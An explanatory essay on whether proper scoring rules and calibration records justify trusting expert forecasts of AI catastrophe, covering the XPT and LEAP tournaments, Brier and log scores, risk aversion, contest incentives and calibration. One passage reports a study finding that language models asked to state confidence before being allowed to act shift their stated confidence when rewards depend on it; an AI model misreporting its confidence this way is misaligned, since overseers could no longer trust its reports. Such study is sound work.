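# Can scoring rules and track records justify trust in expert forecasts of AI risk?

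## Expert probabilities of AI catastrophe and the argument for trusting them

A probability forecast states how likely a defined event is to happen by a given date, such as a 70% chance of rain tomorrow or a 40% chance that a government falls before the summer. For about a decade, researchers have been collecting forecasts of an event with no precedent, a catastrophe caused by artificial intelligence (AI), up to and including human extinction. This probability is nicknamed P(doom), and in the autumn of 2026 discussion of it spread from specialist forums to newspapers.

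Estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction differ enormously. In a 2022 tournament, the median forecaster in a group with proven track records put the chance by 2100 at 0.38%, while the median AI expert put it at 3%. In September 2026, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) that Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, put it above 10% within the next decade. *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports higher estimates. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, said about 50%, without giving a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if nobody regulates the technology or coordinates a slowdown.

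Most people who hear these probabilities cannot check the reasoning behind them. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* argues that an expert consensus is usually safe to trust, but that experts on this subject do not agree on anything. An alternative is to compare the forecasters' track records instead of their arguments. If some forecasters have been right often enough about other things, perhaps their probabilities for AI catastrophe deserve belief too. This approach works well for weather and tolerably well for geopolitics, and the question is whether it also works for AI catastrophe.

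### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The 0.38% and 3% figures come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, a 2024 essay that argues against using such numbers, nonetheless describes the XPT as the most elaborate and best-executed exercise of its kind up to then.

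The tournament had 169 participants, of whom 89 were superforecasters, people with high accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments, mostly on short-run geopolitical questions. The other 80 were domain experts, whom the organisers chose for their knowledge of AI, nuclear war, pandemics or existential risk, regardless of their forecasting record. Over four stages, participants made forecasts, wrote out their reasons and revised both in teams. The organisers offered money for accuracy and for persuasive reasons. They hoped that the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' judgement would lead the two groups towards agreement.

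In the XPT, a catastrophe is an event that kills more than a tenth of humanity (currently about 800 million people) within five years. Extinction means a population below 5,000, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*. The medians for AI appear below, next to the medians for all causes combined, which come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. In the AI rows, "domain expert" means an expert on AI.

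| Event by 2100 | Median superforecaster | Median domain expert |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |

The experts' median probability was about eight times the superforecasters' for AI extinction and between five and six times for AI catastrophe. In percentage points, the two groups differed most on AI and least on nuclear war.

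The medians don't show how widely the experts disagreed. The middle half of the AI experts gave probabilities of extinction from 0.25% to 12%, so at least a quarter of them gave a lower number than the median superforecaster did. (This 12% is the upper quartile for extinction. The experts' median for catastrophe is also 12%.) The experts' median of 3% for extinction therefore summarizes estimates that differed by a factor of nearly fifty, even excluding the highest and lowest quarters. Three quarters of the superforecasters were at 1% or below.

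The two sides did not converge as hoped. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, the peer-reviewed account of the tournament, report that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion. They find this puzzling if participants were weighing evidence as probability theory recommends, but less so if they were looking for confirmation of what they already thought, on questions where embarrassing feedback was decades away. The Forecasting Research Institute then tried a smaller format with 22 people, described in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. The "concerned" group put the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the "sceptical" group put it at 0.12%. The organisers had picked these people because they disagreed, so the wide gap is unsurprising and does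 not measure opinion at large.

Who took part also matters. According to the XPT report, about 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, in which worry about AI is common. The format of a question can matter too. In a companion survey of the general public, the median estimate of extinction risk was 5% when people answered in percentages and about 1 in 15 million when they answered in odds. An employee of the institute, commenting on the announcement in a personal capacity, guessed that the tournament's participants were less susceptible to this effect, which is plausible, but nobody had tested it. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, said in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains."

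### Figures from 2026

The nearest thing to a repeat of the XPT question comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a three-year series of surveys that the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* sets out. The panel includes AI scientists, people from industry, policy researchers and economists, alongside superforecasters and members of the public. In its ninth wave, from May to June 2026, the institute asked about an AI-caused catastrophe on the same definition, more than 10% of humanity dead within five years. It asked for forecasts on two different assumptions about how fast AI would advance up to 2030. The median expert's answers, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), were:

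| AI-caused catastrophe by | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

"Slow" means that AI remains a capable assistant to human workers. "Rapid" means that it matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. Even assuming rapid progress, the 2026 experts gave a probability a little below the 12% that the XPT's AI experts gave without assuming any rate of progress. This difference doesn't show that experts have become less worried, because the two groups are mostly different people and the institute recruited them differently. The published highlights report only the experts' medians for this question, so they can't show whether experts and superforecasters have moved closer together. The highlights do give both groups' forecasts for a much smaller harm, an AI-driven event that kills at least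 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. Superforecasters gave this a higher probability than experts did, 70% against 62%.

The median estimate among AI researchers at large has risen. The research group AI Impacts has surveyed them since 2016. It asks for the probability that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" (quoted in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 2026). The median answer was 5% in 2023. The next round, with answers from December 2024, was published in September 2026. Its median was 10% and its mean 18.3%, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), and Hanania gives the quartiles as 1% and 25%. About one in ten of the invited researchers responded, and the survey probably under-represents staff at the leading AI companies, who publish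 less than they used to.

This figure cannot be compared directly with the XPT's 3%, because the survey question has no deadline and counts a future in which humans survive but have permanently lost control. Most comparisons in this area have the same problem. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a three-round study, 272 experts put the probability of a "catastrophic" outcome by 2030 above 10% for 18 of 24 AI risks. LEAP's figures for the same year are much lower, at 0.08% to 1%. But the study's examples of a catastrophic outcome were more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, and a million deaths is one eight-hundredth of the XPT threshold.

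Reporting can also change a forecast's deadline. Hubinger's claim was about the next ten years. His colleague Jacob Coxon had resigned the same week with a warning that mentioned the end of the decade but gave no percentage. The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026) attributes a forecast of more than 10% by 2030 to a single Anthropic researcher. This appears to combine the two statements, and it is a far stronger claim than Hubinger made.

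So the spread has not visibly narrowed. Only part of it comes from people answering different questions. When researchers answered the same AI Impacts question at the same time, the upper quartile of their answers was still 25 times the lower.

### What the numbers are

The word "probability" covers at least three different things, and arguments about P(doom) often slide from one to another.

A probability can mean a *frequency*. If 4 in every 100 drivers in a city had an accident last year, the probability of an accident for those drivers is 4% in this sense. An insurer who applies that figure to a new customer places the customer in a reference class, the set of similar cases from which the frequency comes.

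Probability can mean an *objective chance*, a feature of the world that does not depend on what anyone believes. The standard example is radioactive decay. On the usual reading of the physics, a tritium atom has a one-half chance of decaying within about 12.3 years.

It can also mean a *credence*, a person's degree of belief in a proposition, on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin and covers it with a hand. The coin has already landed heads or tails, but an onlooker who has not seen it is right to have a credence of exactly one half in heads.

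The XPT's 3% is the median of a set of credences. It is not a frequency, because there have been no AI-caused extinctions and there is no obvious set of trials in which to count them. Philosophers dispute whether AI catastrophe has an objective chance at all, and if it has one, nobody has a theory from which to calculate it. The 2024 essay contrasts AI with asteroids. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can relate an asteroid's size to how often one that size arrives, so they can use frequencies and physics to extrapolate to impacts large enough to threaten civilisation. The AI estimate has no comparable basis. Portfolio makes the same point about the AI Impacts survey, whose percentages are expert estimates of an unprecedented risk and are not based on a measured frequency.

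Public discussion tends to overlook that these probabilities are personal credences. Hubinger's post, which Harford (2026) quotes in *The problem with P(doom)*, presented the estimate as a credence with the words "I personally think". The Los Angeles Times asked in its headline whether there "really" is a 10% chance, as though the number were a fact about the world that someone could check. A credence can still be well or badly founded, and one person's 20% for rain may deserve far more attention than another's. It is difficult to tell which credences are well founded, and track records are one possible way to do so.

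### What a track record is

Suppose a weather forecaster announces a probability of rain every morning for a year. Each evening the question resolves, meaning its outcome is known, and the forecast can be scored, for instance by the squared distance between the stated probability and what happened. At the end of the year, the forecaster has a track record of 365 scored forecasts.

A single day's weather is little evidence of whether a forecaster's probabilities are accurate. Rain on a day with a 20% forecast does not refute the forecast, since 20% is not zero. But anyone can count how often it rained across all the days on which the forecaster said 20%. If there were 60 such days and it rained on about 12, the stated probability and the frequency agree. If the same holds for the days at 50%, at 80% and so on, the forecaster is well calibrated.

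All this requires questions that resolve. Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose research produced the idea of superforecasters, helped to organise the XPT. According to Harford, his method was simply to tie the forecast to an objective measure, set a deadline and wait. Harford objects that waiting is not a wholly satisfactory way to test a forecast that all humans will die.

### The argument for trust

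People who recommend relying on good forecasters rarely explain why. The 2024 essay gives the reasoning in one sentence, on behalf of a forecaster who has not shown any method: "you can trust this estimate because of my track record". The full argument has five steps.

1. *The report is honest.* The probability that the forecaster announces is the one that he or she believes.
2. *The record shows calibration.* On the questions that have resolved, the forecaster's stated probabilities agree with the frequencies.
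3. *The record is large enough to show skill.* A forecaster with no special ability would have been unlikely to produce it by luck.
4. *The skill extends to AI catastrophe.* Whatever made the forecaster accurate about elections or oil prices also works on this question.
5. *The listener should therefore adopt the number.* He or she should defer, which means taking the forecaster's probability, wholly or in part, as his or her own credence.

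Each step can fail while the others hold. Carissa Véliz, an Oxford philosopher who has written a book on prediction, told The Irish Times that dire forecasts may be partly a marketing strategy for some people. If she is right about a given forecaster, the first step fails, however good the record. A sincere forecaster can still be badly calibrated, and a calibrated record over ten questions may be luck. The 2024 essay illustrates a failure of the fourth step with someone who has called election after election correctly and then announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year; few listeners would start preparing, despite the forecaster's record.

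The last step can also fail because two groups with good records may give different probabilities. In the XPT, superforecasters and domain experts performed about equally well overall on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Yet one group's median probability of AI-caused extinction is eight times the other's. Véliz thinks the superforecasters are probably nearer the truth, but she also says that the predictions are all over the place "because we are clueless".

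If a step fails, the forecaster's record is no reason to believe their number. The number could still be right, and it might have other support, such as a good argument.

The steps may also be stronger for some kinds of forecast than for others. Forecasts of AI *capabilities*, or what AI systems will be able to do by some date, can resolve within years and sometimes sooner. In April and May 2026 the LEAP panel forecast the length of the software tasks that the best AI system would complete with 80% success by the end of the year. METR, the organisation that measures this, defines a task's length as the time it takes a human expert. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts and 3.5 for superforecasters, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that METR published a result of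 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, before the survey had closed. The two groups also nearly agreed about the longer run, with median dates of 2050 and 2047 for AI that outperforms top professionals at almost all non-physical work, if it arrives this century. A forecaster can build up a record on questions like METR's in a few years, but nobody has a record on AI-caused catastrophes that kill a tenth of humanity.

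## What a proper scoring rule guarantees

The first step in the argument for trust is that forecasters report their beliefs honestly. This is hard to verify because nobody can observe what a forecaster believes, but an organiser can score forecasts so that a forecaster expects the best score from reporting honestly.

Some scoring rules reward forecasters for misstating their beliefs. Suppose each forecaster loses points equal to the difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who believes there is a 70% chance of rain, and says so, has a 70% chance of losing 0.3 points and a 30% chance of losing 0.7, for an average loss of 0.42. If the same person says 100%, the average loss is only 0.30, so they can expect a better score by claiming to be certain.

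### The Brier score and the log score

Squaring the distance solves the problem and gives the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025), Brier was the first to look for a rule that forecasters could not exploit by misreporting their beliefs.

Write p for the probability that the forecaster believes and r for the one that he or she reports. The loss is (1 − r)² if the event happens and r² if it doesn't, so the forecaster expects to lose

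p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r².

Multiplying this out gives r² − 2pr + p, which is the same as

(r − p)² + p(1 − p).

The second term, p(1 − p), depends only on how uncertain the forecaster is, so the report does not affect it. The first term is zero when r equals p and positive otherwise, so only an honest report minimizes the expected loss. Any other report raises it by the square of the distance between r and p. A forecaster who believes the probability is 70% but reports 90% has an expected loss of 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25. Reporting 70% would give an expected loss of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, which is lower by 0.04, or 0.2 squared.

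A scoring rule is *proper* if no report has a better expected score than the honest one, and *strictly proper* if every other report has a worse one. The expectation uses the forecaster's own probabilities.

The other common strictly proper rule is the log score, the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. This is never above zero, so statisticians often drop the minus sign and treat it as a loss. Both rules are in everyday use: the forecasting site Good Judgment Open scores its users with the Brier score and its rival Metaculus with the log score. For a forecaster who believes 70%, the expected losses (with natural logarithms) are:

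| Report | Brier score | Log score, as a loss |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 70% | 0.21 | 0.61 |
| 90% | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| 99% | 0.29 | 1.39 |
| 100% | 0.30 | infinite |

Under the log score, misreporting a belief lowers the forecaster's expected score by an amount called the Kullback-Leibler divergence. It measures how much more surprised, on average, someone who believed the report would be than someone who held the forecaster's real belief. Surprise here means the log loss, which is large when something happens that one thought unlikely. Reporting 90% on a belief of 70% lowers the expected score by 0.15, using natural logarithms. Reporting 100% lowers it by an infinite amount, because the forecaster thinks there is a 30% chance that the event won't happen, in which case the log score would be negative infinity.

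### Where proper rules come from

The Brier and log scores belong to an infinite family of proper scoring rules, each of which can be drawn as a curve. The horizontal axis is the forecaster's belief p, from 0 to 1, and the height is the score that an honest forecaster with that belief expects. For the Brier score, made negative so that higher is better, the height is −p(1 − p). This curve is a shallow bowl, with a height of zero at both edges and −0.25 in the middle.

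For the forecaster who reports 90%, the expected score lies on the straight line that touches the bowl at 0.9. This line meets the right-hand edge at −0.01, the Brier score if the event happens, and the left-hand edge at −0.81, the score if it doesn't. At 0.7 the line is at −0.25, which is the score someone who believes 70% expects from reporting 90%. The bowl is at −0.21 there. A line that touches the bowl at one point lies below it everywhere else, so someone who believes 70% can reach the bowl at 0.7 only by reporting 70%. Reporting 90% instead lowers their expected score by 0.04.

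Any strictly convex curve, meaning one that bends upwards everywhere, produces a strictly proper rule in the same way as the Brier bowl, and every strictly proper rule with finite scores comes from such a curve. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) recommends this picture as perhaps the best way to think about proper rules. John McCarthy published the basic result in 1956. Leonard Savage developed it in 1971 as part of a theory of personal probability, Mark Schervish gave a version for yes-or-no events in 1989, and Tilmann Gneiting and Adrian Raftery extended it to almost any kind of outcome in 2007.

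Imagine a doctor who treats a patient if the probability of disease is above some threshold. The threshold is low if missing a disease is much worse than treating a healthy person. A forecast does harm when it falls on the wrong side of the threshold. In Schervish's version, every proper rule for yes-or-no events is, in effect, an average of this harm over all possible thresholds, and the choice of curve determines how much weight each threshold gets. According to *Decision-Aligned Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification* (Schneider, Rochussen and colleagues, 2026), the Brier score weights all thresholds equally. The log score gives a threshold c the weight 1/(c(1 − c)), which makes a threshold of 1% count about 25 times as much as one of 50%, and the weight grows without limit towards 0 and 1. Schneider and colleagues object to both scores because few real decisions fit either pattern.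 They would rather match the weights to the decisions that people will use the forecasts for.

The weights matter because two proper rules can rank the same forecasters differently. Suppose that an event happens 10% of the time, and that one forecaster always says 1% while another always says 20%. Compared with always saying 10%, saying 1% loses an average of 0.0081 more per question on the Brier score and saying 20% loses 0.0100 more, so the forecaster who says 1% does better. On the log score the extra losses are 0.14 and 0.04, so the one who says 20% does better. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in the middle of the scale. When the true probability is 70%, a forecaster who says 51% does better on the Brier score than one who says 90%, but worse on the spherical score, which is also proper.

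More data does not settle such disagreements. Waghmare and Ziegel note that with unlimited questions a perfect forecaster ranks first under every proper rule, but that the ranking of imperfect forecasters, which all real ones are, can still depend on the rule. The choice of rule matters a good deal when the probabilities are small and the forecasters differ by a large factor, as they do over AI catastrophe.

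### Sincerity without knowledge

A proper scoring rule gives forecasters an incentive to report what they believe, whether or not they are well informed. Suppose each event in a series has either a 90% or a 10% chance of happening. One forecaster knows which events are which, while another has no idea and believes 50% every time. Under the Brier score, both minimize their expected loss by reporting their beliefs. The informed forecaster expects to lose 0.09 per question and the ignorant one 0.25. A listener can use their scores to tell them apart once the events have resolved, but the rule gives the listener no way to do so when they make their forecasts.

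A forecaster can be sincere and confident but ignorant. If he believes an event has a 2% chance when such events happen 30% of the time, a proper scoring rule still encourages him to report 2%.

The rules give forecasters some reason to learn. In the example, finding out which events are likely would cut the ignorant forecaster's expected loss from 0.25 to 0.09, and the bowl shape guarantees that information never makes the expected score worse. A designer can also set the payments so that people who know nothing would rather not take part, an idea that *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (2012) traces to work from the year before. But this deters only people who know they are ignorant, because someone who is wrongly confident expects a good score and will still take part.

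So a proper scoring rule establishes, at best, only the first of the five steps in the argument for trust. Many of the best-known estimates of the risk of AI catastrophe lack even that support, because they are personal estimates that researchers posted online or gave to newspapers, and nobody scores them.

### Risk aversion

The proof of propriety assumes that the forecaster wants the highest expected score. If the score is paid in money, this means caring only about the average payment, but most people also care about how much the payment could vary.

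Risk aversion pulls reports towards 50% when forecasters are paid according to their Brier scores. Suppose an organiser pays $100 minus 100 times the Brier score, and a forecaster believes that an event has an 80% chance. The honest report pays $96 if the event happens and $36 if it doesn't, an average of $84. A report of 70% pays $91 or $51, an average of $83. Many people would give up a dollar on average to raise the worst case by $15. Someone whose satisfaction grows with the square root of the money, a common textbook model of risk aversion, would prefer the 70% report to the honest one.

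The *binarized scoring rule*, which the economists Tanjim Hossain and Ryo Okui published in 2013, is designed to correct for risk aversion by paying in lottery tickets. The prize is fixed, and a better score means a higher chance of winning it. Since the only outcomes are winning and losing, anyone who prefers winning should maximise the chance of it, however much they dislike risk. Someone who believes the probability is 80% has an 84% chance of the prize if they report 80%, and an 83% chance if they report 70%.

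The repair has not worked as well in the laboratory as the theory predicts. In *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022) told students the chance that a computer would select a red urn over a blue one, then asked them to report that chance, with $8 as the prize. One group saw exactly how each possible report would change their odds of winning. The working-paper version, *Belief Elicitation* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2020), reports error rates above 40% when the incentives were transparent, and only 15% of participants consistently told the truth. The false reports tended towards 50%.

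A second group, which got no figures about the incentives, made far fewer false reports, and its errors did not lean consistently in one direction. A third group started without the figures and learned them gradually from feedback. Its reports were about as truthful as the second group's at first and about as false as the first group's by the end. The experimenters also asked people to choose between the lotteries alone, with no forecasting. Most did not pick the one with the highest chance of winning, so the problem seems to lie in the incentives rather than the forecasting task.

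Part of the explanation is that a small lie barely lowers the participant's overall chance of winning. The reduction is the square of the distance between the report and the true belief, so a report that is off by 10 percentage points lowers the chance by one percentage point, or 8 cents on an $8 prize. The same lie can greatly improve the participant's chance if the unlikely outcome occurs. If a participant believes an event is 99% likely, reporting 89% instead raises the chance of winning when the event doesn't happen from 2% to 21%.

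Proper rules can still help. The same economists cite earlier experiments in which proper rules drew out better answers than improper ones, and improper rules did better than no payment. But their later review, *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (2024), concludes that the most popular methods discourage truthful reports in practice. It is uncertain whether professional forecasters would behave like students playing for $8. If they did, they would shift their reports towards 50% and so inflate small probabilities, which matter most for catastrophe.

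### Contests with one winner

Most organisers rank forecasters and reward those at the top, rather than paying every forecaster by score. A forecaster who wants to come first has different incentives from one who wants a good score.

*Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which three people forecast one event with a true probability of 50%. Alice says 50%, Bob 90% and Charlie 10%. Bob gets the best score if the event happens and Charlie does if it doesn't, so Alice cannot win even though she is by far the best forecaster. If she said 0% or 100% instead, she would win half the time.

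Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007), in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, analysed this kind of rivalry and found that a forecaster who wants to beat another should typically report a probability closer to 0 or 1 than the one they believe. Well-calibrated forecasters who do this look overconfident to anyone who takes their reports as their real beliefs. The problem also arises in practice. In 2017 Andrew Landgraf won a contest to predict college basketball results on Kaggle, a site for machine-learning competitions. He explained afterwards that he had modelled both the games and his competitors' likely entries, and then "searched for the submission with the highest chance of finishing with a prize."

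*Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2024) shows that the incentive to exaggerate does not always fade as the number of questions grows, though many people had assumed it would, and that forecasters can also gain by understating their confidence. In the paper's example, one forecaster knows that each event has a 90% chance of going a certain way, and her rivals know nothing and say 50%. If she reports 90%, she wins when more than 70% of the events go as expected. If she reports 70%, she gives up some accuracy but wins when more than 60% do. With 32 events, though, she would lose fewer than one contest in a thousand by being honest, so the incentive to understate is small. Monroe and colleagues also find conditions under which two contestants stay close to the truth, chiefly that each has some chance of winning and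 is unsure what the other will report.

The superforecasters were chosen through a contest of this type. The Good Judgment Project, the geopolitical tournament that created the title, gave it to the 2% of participants with the best Brier scores, along with a paid trip to a conference. Propriety alone therefore doesn't guarantee that the forecasts that earned them the title were sincere. This doesn't show that they exaggerated, and the tournament had many questions, which limits how much luck and exaggeration could have helped anyone.

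Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest can make honesty strictly the best strategy if the forecasts and outcomes alone determine the winner, so the organiser has to introduce chance. Their mechanism, ELF, is a lottery in which every forecaster starts with an equal chance of winning. The organiser then raises or lowers each forecaster's chance according to how far their score is above or below the average of the others' scores. This comparison comes from a payment scheme in Kilgour and Gerchak's *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules* (2004).

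Suppose one forecaster thinks an event is 80% likely and another thinks it is 90% likely. In an ordinary contest, the first forecaster's chance of winning, by her own estimate, is 20% if she reports honestly and 80% if she reports just above 90%. Under ELF, her chance is 50.5% if she reports honestly and 49.9% if she reports 91%. This removes her reason to exaggerate, but the lottery also barely favours the better forecaster.

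Running a separate lottery for each question and giving the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries favors skilled forecasters over time, but it may take a very long time. The original guarantee required about a million questions to pick a nearly best forecaster out of 100, while the 2017 basketball contest had 442 entrants and the equivalent of 2,278 questions. Frongillo and colleagues proved that far fewer are enough. They also adapted a machine learning method that needs roughly as few questions as a contest among perfectly honest people, but it allows small departures from honest reporting.

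Exaggeration can sometimes help the audience. Witkowski and colleagues cite a result that, in one standard model, a simple average of exaggerated forecasts is more accurate than a simple average of honest ones, because simple averaging produces forecasts that aren't extreme enough. More sophisticated ways of combining forecasts are more accurate than a simple average and can use honest reports. Someone deciding whether to adopt one person's forecast, however, isn't helped by another person's exaggeration in the opposite direction.

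### Rewards outside the score

A forecaster may also gain or lose from the forecast itself, whatever happens later. An alarming forecast can attract attention, funding or support for a law, and a reassuring one can please an employer or protect a reputation for level-headedness.

Suppose a forecaster cares about their Brier score but also receives an outside benefit of 0.2 × r, where r is the probability they report. Their best report is then p + 0.1, where p is the probability they believe. A person who believes 5% will say 15%, because this worsens the expected score by 0.01 but adds 0.02 to the outside benefit. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (Lovén, Do and colleagues, 2026) derives the general formula, in which the shift is the weight on the outside reward divided by twice the weight on the score. It also proves that any reward that varies with the report breaks strict propriety.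 Even a tiny reward has some effect, because a very small departure from the forecaster's true belief barely worsens the expected score.

They study AI systems that must state how confident they are before they get permission to act, and their experiments with several language models bore out their predictions. Whether a wish for attention or influence shifts human experts' forecasts of AI risk, and by how much, is a separate empirical question. If a forecaster's motive is known, the mathematics gives the direction of the shift, but motives differ between forecasters, so a listener can't correct for them by adjusting every forecast in the same direction.

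Lovén and colleagues suggest that the person who states the probability should have no stake in what follows from it. This is hard to arrange for AI catastrophe, because many of the people who know the technology best work for the companies that build it or campaign to restrain those companies. Making the score matter more to the forecaster would also reduce the distortion, but only on questions that will resolve while the forecaster still cares about the score.

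Advocates pose a further difficulty because they want their forecasts to change a decision, and the decision may change the outcome. Research on forecasts that guide decisions shows that a scoring rule can still reward honesty if the decision-maker commits in advance to choosing partly at random, gives every available option some chance of being chosen, and adjusts the scores for those chances. A government that wanted honest forecasts of what would happen with and without a law on AI would have to decide partly at random whether to pass it.

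## What a calibration record shows, and how it can be earned without knowledge

A proper scoring rule gives a forecaster a reason to be sincere. The next step in the argument for trust is a record of calibration. It is easy to check and useful to a listener, but a forecaster can earn one without knowing anything about the events they forecast.

### Building a calibration table

*A Proof of Calibration Via Blackwell's Approachability Theorem* describes how psychologists measure calibration. They divide probability forecasts into ten ranges, from 0–10% up to 90–100%, and plot how often the events forecast in each range happened against the range's midpoint. If the points lie close to a 45-degree line, the forecaster is calibrated.

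Here is a table for an imaginary forecaster with 200 resolved questions, who used only three probabilities:

| Forecast | Questions | Events that happened | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80 | 12 | 15% |
| 50% | 40 | 20 | 50% |
| 90% | 80 | 68 | 85% |

This forecaster is slightly overconfident, because at the high and low ends, the observed frequencies are less extreme than the forecasts. Some real records are better. Foster and Hart (2021), in *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration*, reproduce one from FiveThirtyEight, an American site known for election and sports forecasts. By June 2019, the site had given a 10% chance to 107,962 outcomes, and 9% of them happened.

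Calibration lets a listener take a forecast at face value. In Foster and Hart's example, a traveller in a strange city can decide to carry an umbrella whenever the forecast is above 70%, without first studying the local forecaster's habits. They also describe an online retailer whose old sales model was badly calibrated, so the staff who placed orders had learned to buy more than it suggested. When the company switched to a model that was calibrated and much more accurate, it lost money until the staff stopped adjusting its forecasts.

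### Splitting the Brier score

Calibration is only one part of accuracy. The meteorologist Allan Murphy split the average Brier score into three parts:

Brier score = reliability − resolution of forecasts + uncertainty

*Reliability*, despite its name, is the calibration error. It is the squared gap between the forecast and the frequency in each row of the table, averaged over all the forecasts. The gap is 5 percentage points for the 80% of forecasts in the outer rows and zero for the rest, so reliability is 0.8 × 0.05² = 0.002.

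The *resolution of forecasts* is the squared distance between each row's frequency and the overall frequency, averaged in the same way. Half of the 200 events happened, and the frequencies in the outer rows are 35 percentage points from that, which gives 0.8 × 0.35² = 0.098. The formula subtracts resolution because a lower Brier score is better.

*Uncertainty* is b(1 − b), where b is the overall frequency. It depends only on the events, and here it is at its maximum, 0.25. The forecaster's score is therefore 0.002 − 0.098 + 0.25 = 0.154. Scoring the 200 forecasts individually gives the same result.

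The formula follows from the algebra that makes the Brier score proper. If every forecast in a row is f and the events happen with frequency o, the average squared error in that row is (f − o)² + o(1 − o). Averaging the first term over the rows gives reliability. The second term is the variation in outcomes within a row. Its average over the rows is the total variation, b(1 − b), minus resolution, which is the variation between rows.

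The decomposition also explains why the informed forecaster, who says 90% or 10% and sees events happen at those rates, scores better than the ignorant one, who always says 50%. If half of the events happen, both are perfectly calibrated, so reliability is zero for both. The ignorant forecaster's resolution is also zero, because she gives every event the same probability, so she scores the full 0.25. The informed forecaster's predictions let a listener distinguish likely events from unlikely ones. The frequency in each of his rows is 40 percentage points from the overall frequency, so his resolution is 0.4² = 0.16 and he scores 0.25 − 0.16 = 0.09.

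A badly calibrated forecaster can be better than a calibrated one. Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, imagine a place where it rains every other day. Someone who says 50% every day is calibrated and gets a Brier score of 0.25, where lower is better. Someone who says 75% before each wet day and 25% before each dry one is badly calibrated, since it always rains after the first forecast and never after the second. But this forecaster scores 0.0625, and anyone who notices the pattern in the forecasts can use them to predict the weather perfectly. Foster and Hart identify expertise with this ability to sort days into groups that turn out alike, and conclude that testers should judge experts by the Brier score instead of calibration alone.

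Wisconsin's public schools use a computer system to predict whether pupils will graduate on time. Its probabilities are not well calibrated, but its sorting is still useful because the pupils it places in the "high risk" category graduate less often than the others (Derr, Finocchiaro and Williamson, 2025, *Three Types of Calibration with Properties and their Semantic and Formal Relationships*).

### Why a coherent forecaster expects to be calibrated

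Dawid proved in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982) that a coherent Bayesian, someone whose credences obey the laws of probability and who updates them on new evidence as those laws require, must expect to be calibrated. Each day, Dawid's forecaster gives a probability for the next day's event, having seen how all the earlier ones turned out. An examiner then picks a set of days, using any rule that relies only on information available before the outcome, such as "all days with a forecast near 30%" or "all days after rain". The forecaster must give probability 1 to the claim that, if the set grows without limit, the average forecast for those days and the proportion of events that occurred will converge.

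The proof treats forecasting as a fair game. When the forecaster says 30%, he believes there is a 30% chance that the outcome (1 or 0) will exceed his forecast by 0.7 and a 70% chance that it will fall short by 0.3, so he expects an average error of zero. This is true every day, whatever has happened before. The errors therefore add up like a gambler's winnings from small fair bets, and their average tends to zero over a long enough run.

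The forecaster has to rule out being miscalibrated, whatever the evidence. Suppose that every day he names a temperature that he thinks the real temperature has a 50% chance of exceeding, and that after several years it has done so on 80% of days. Most people would conclude that his estimates are too low and raise them. But his forecasts already take account of everything he has seen, including his past errors. If he shifts today's 50% because of his record, he is giving the same event two different probabilities on the same information, which is incoherent. Dawid considered this a paradox, because real forecasters are often miscalibrated and no sensible one would rule it out.

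The certainty would be justified if some set of credences stayed calibrated whatever happened. Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, showed that none does. For any coherent forecaster, some possible pattern of weather makes the frequencies differ from the forecasts. For instance, if it rained exactly when the forecast was below 50%, rain would follow every forecast of 30% and no forecast of 60%.

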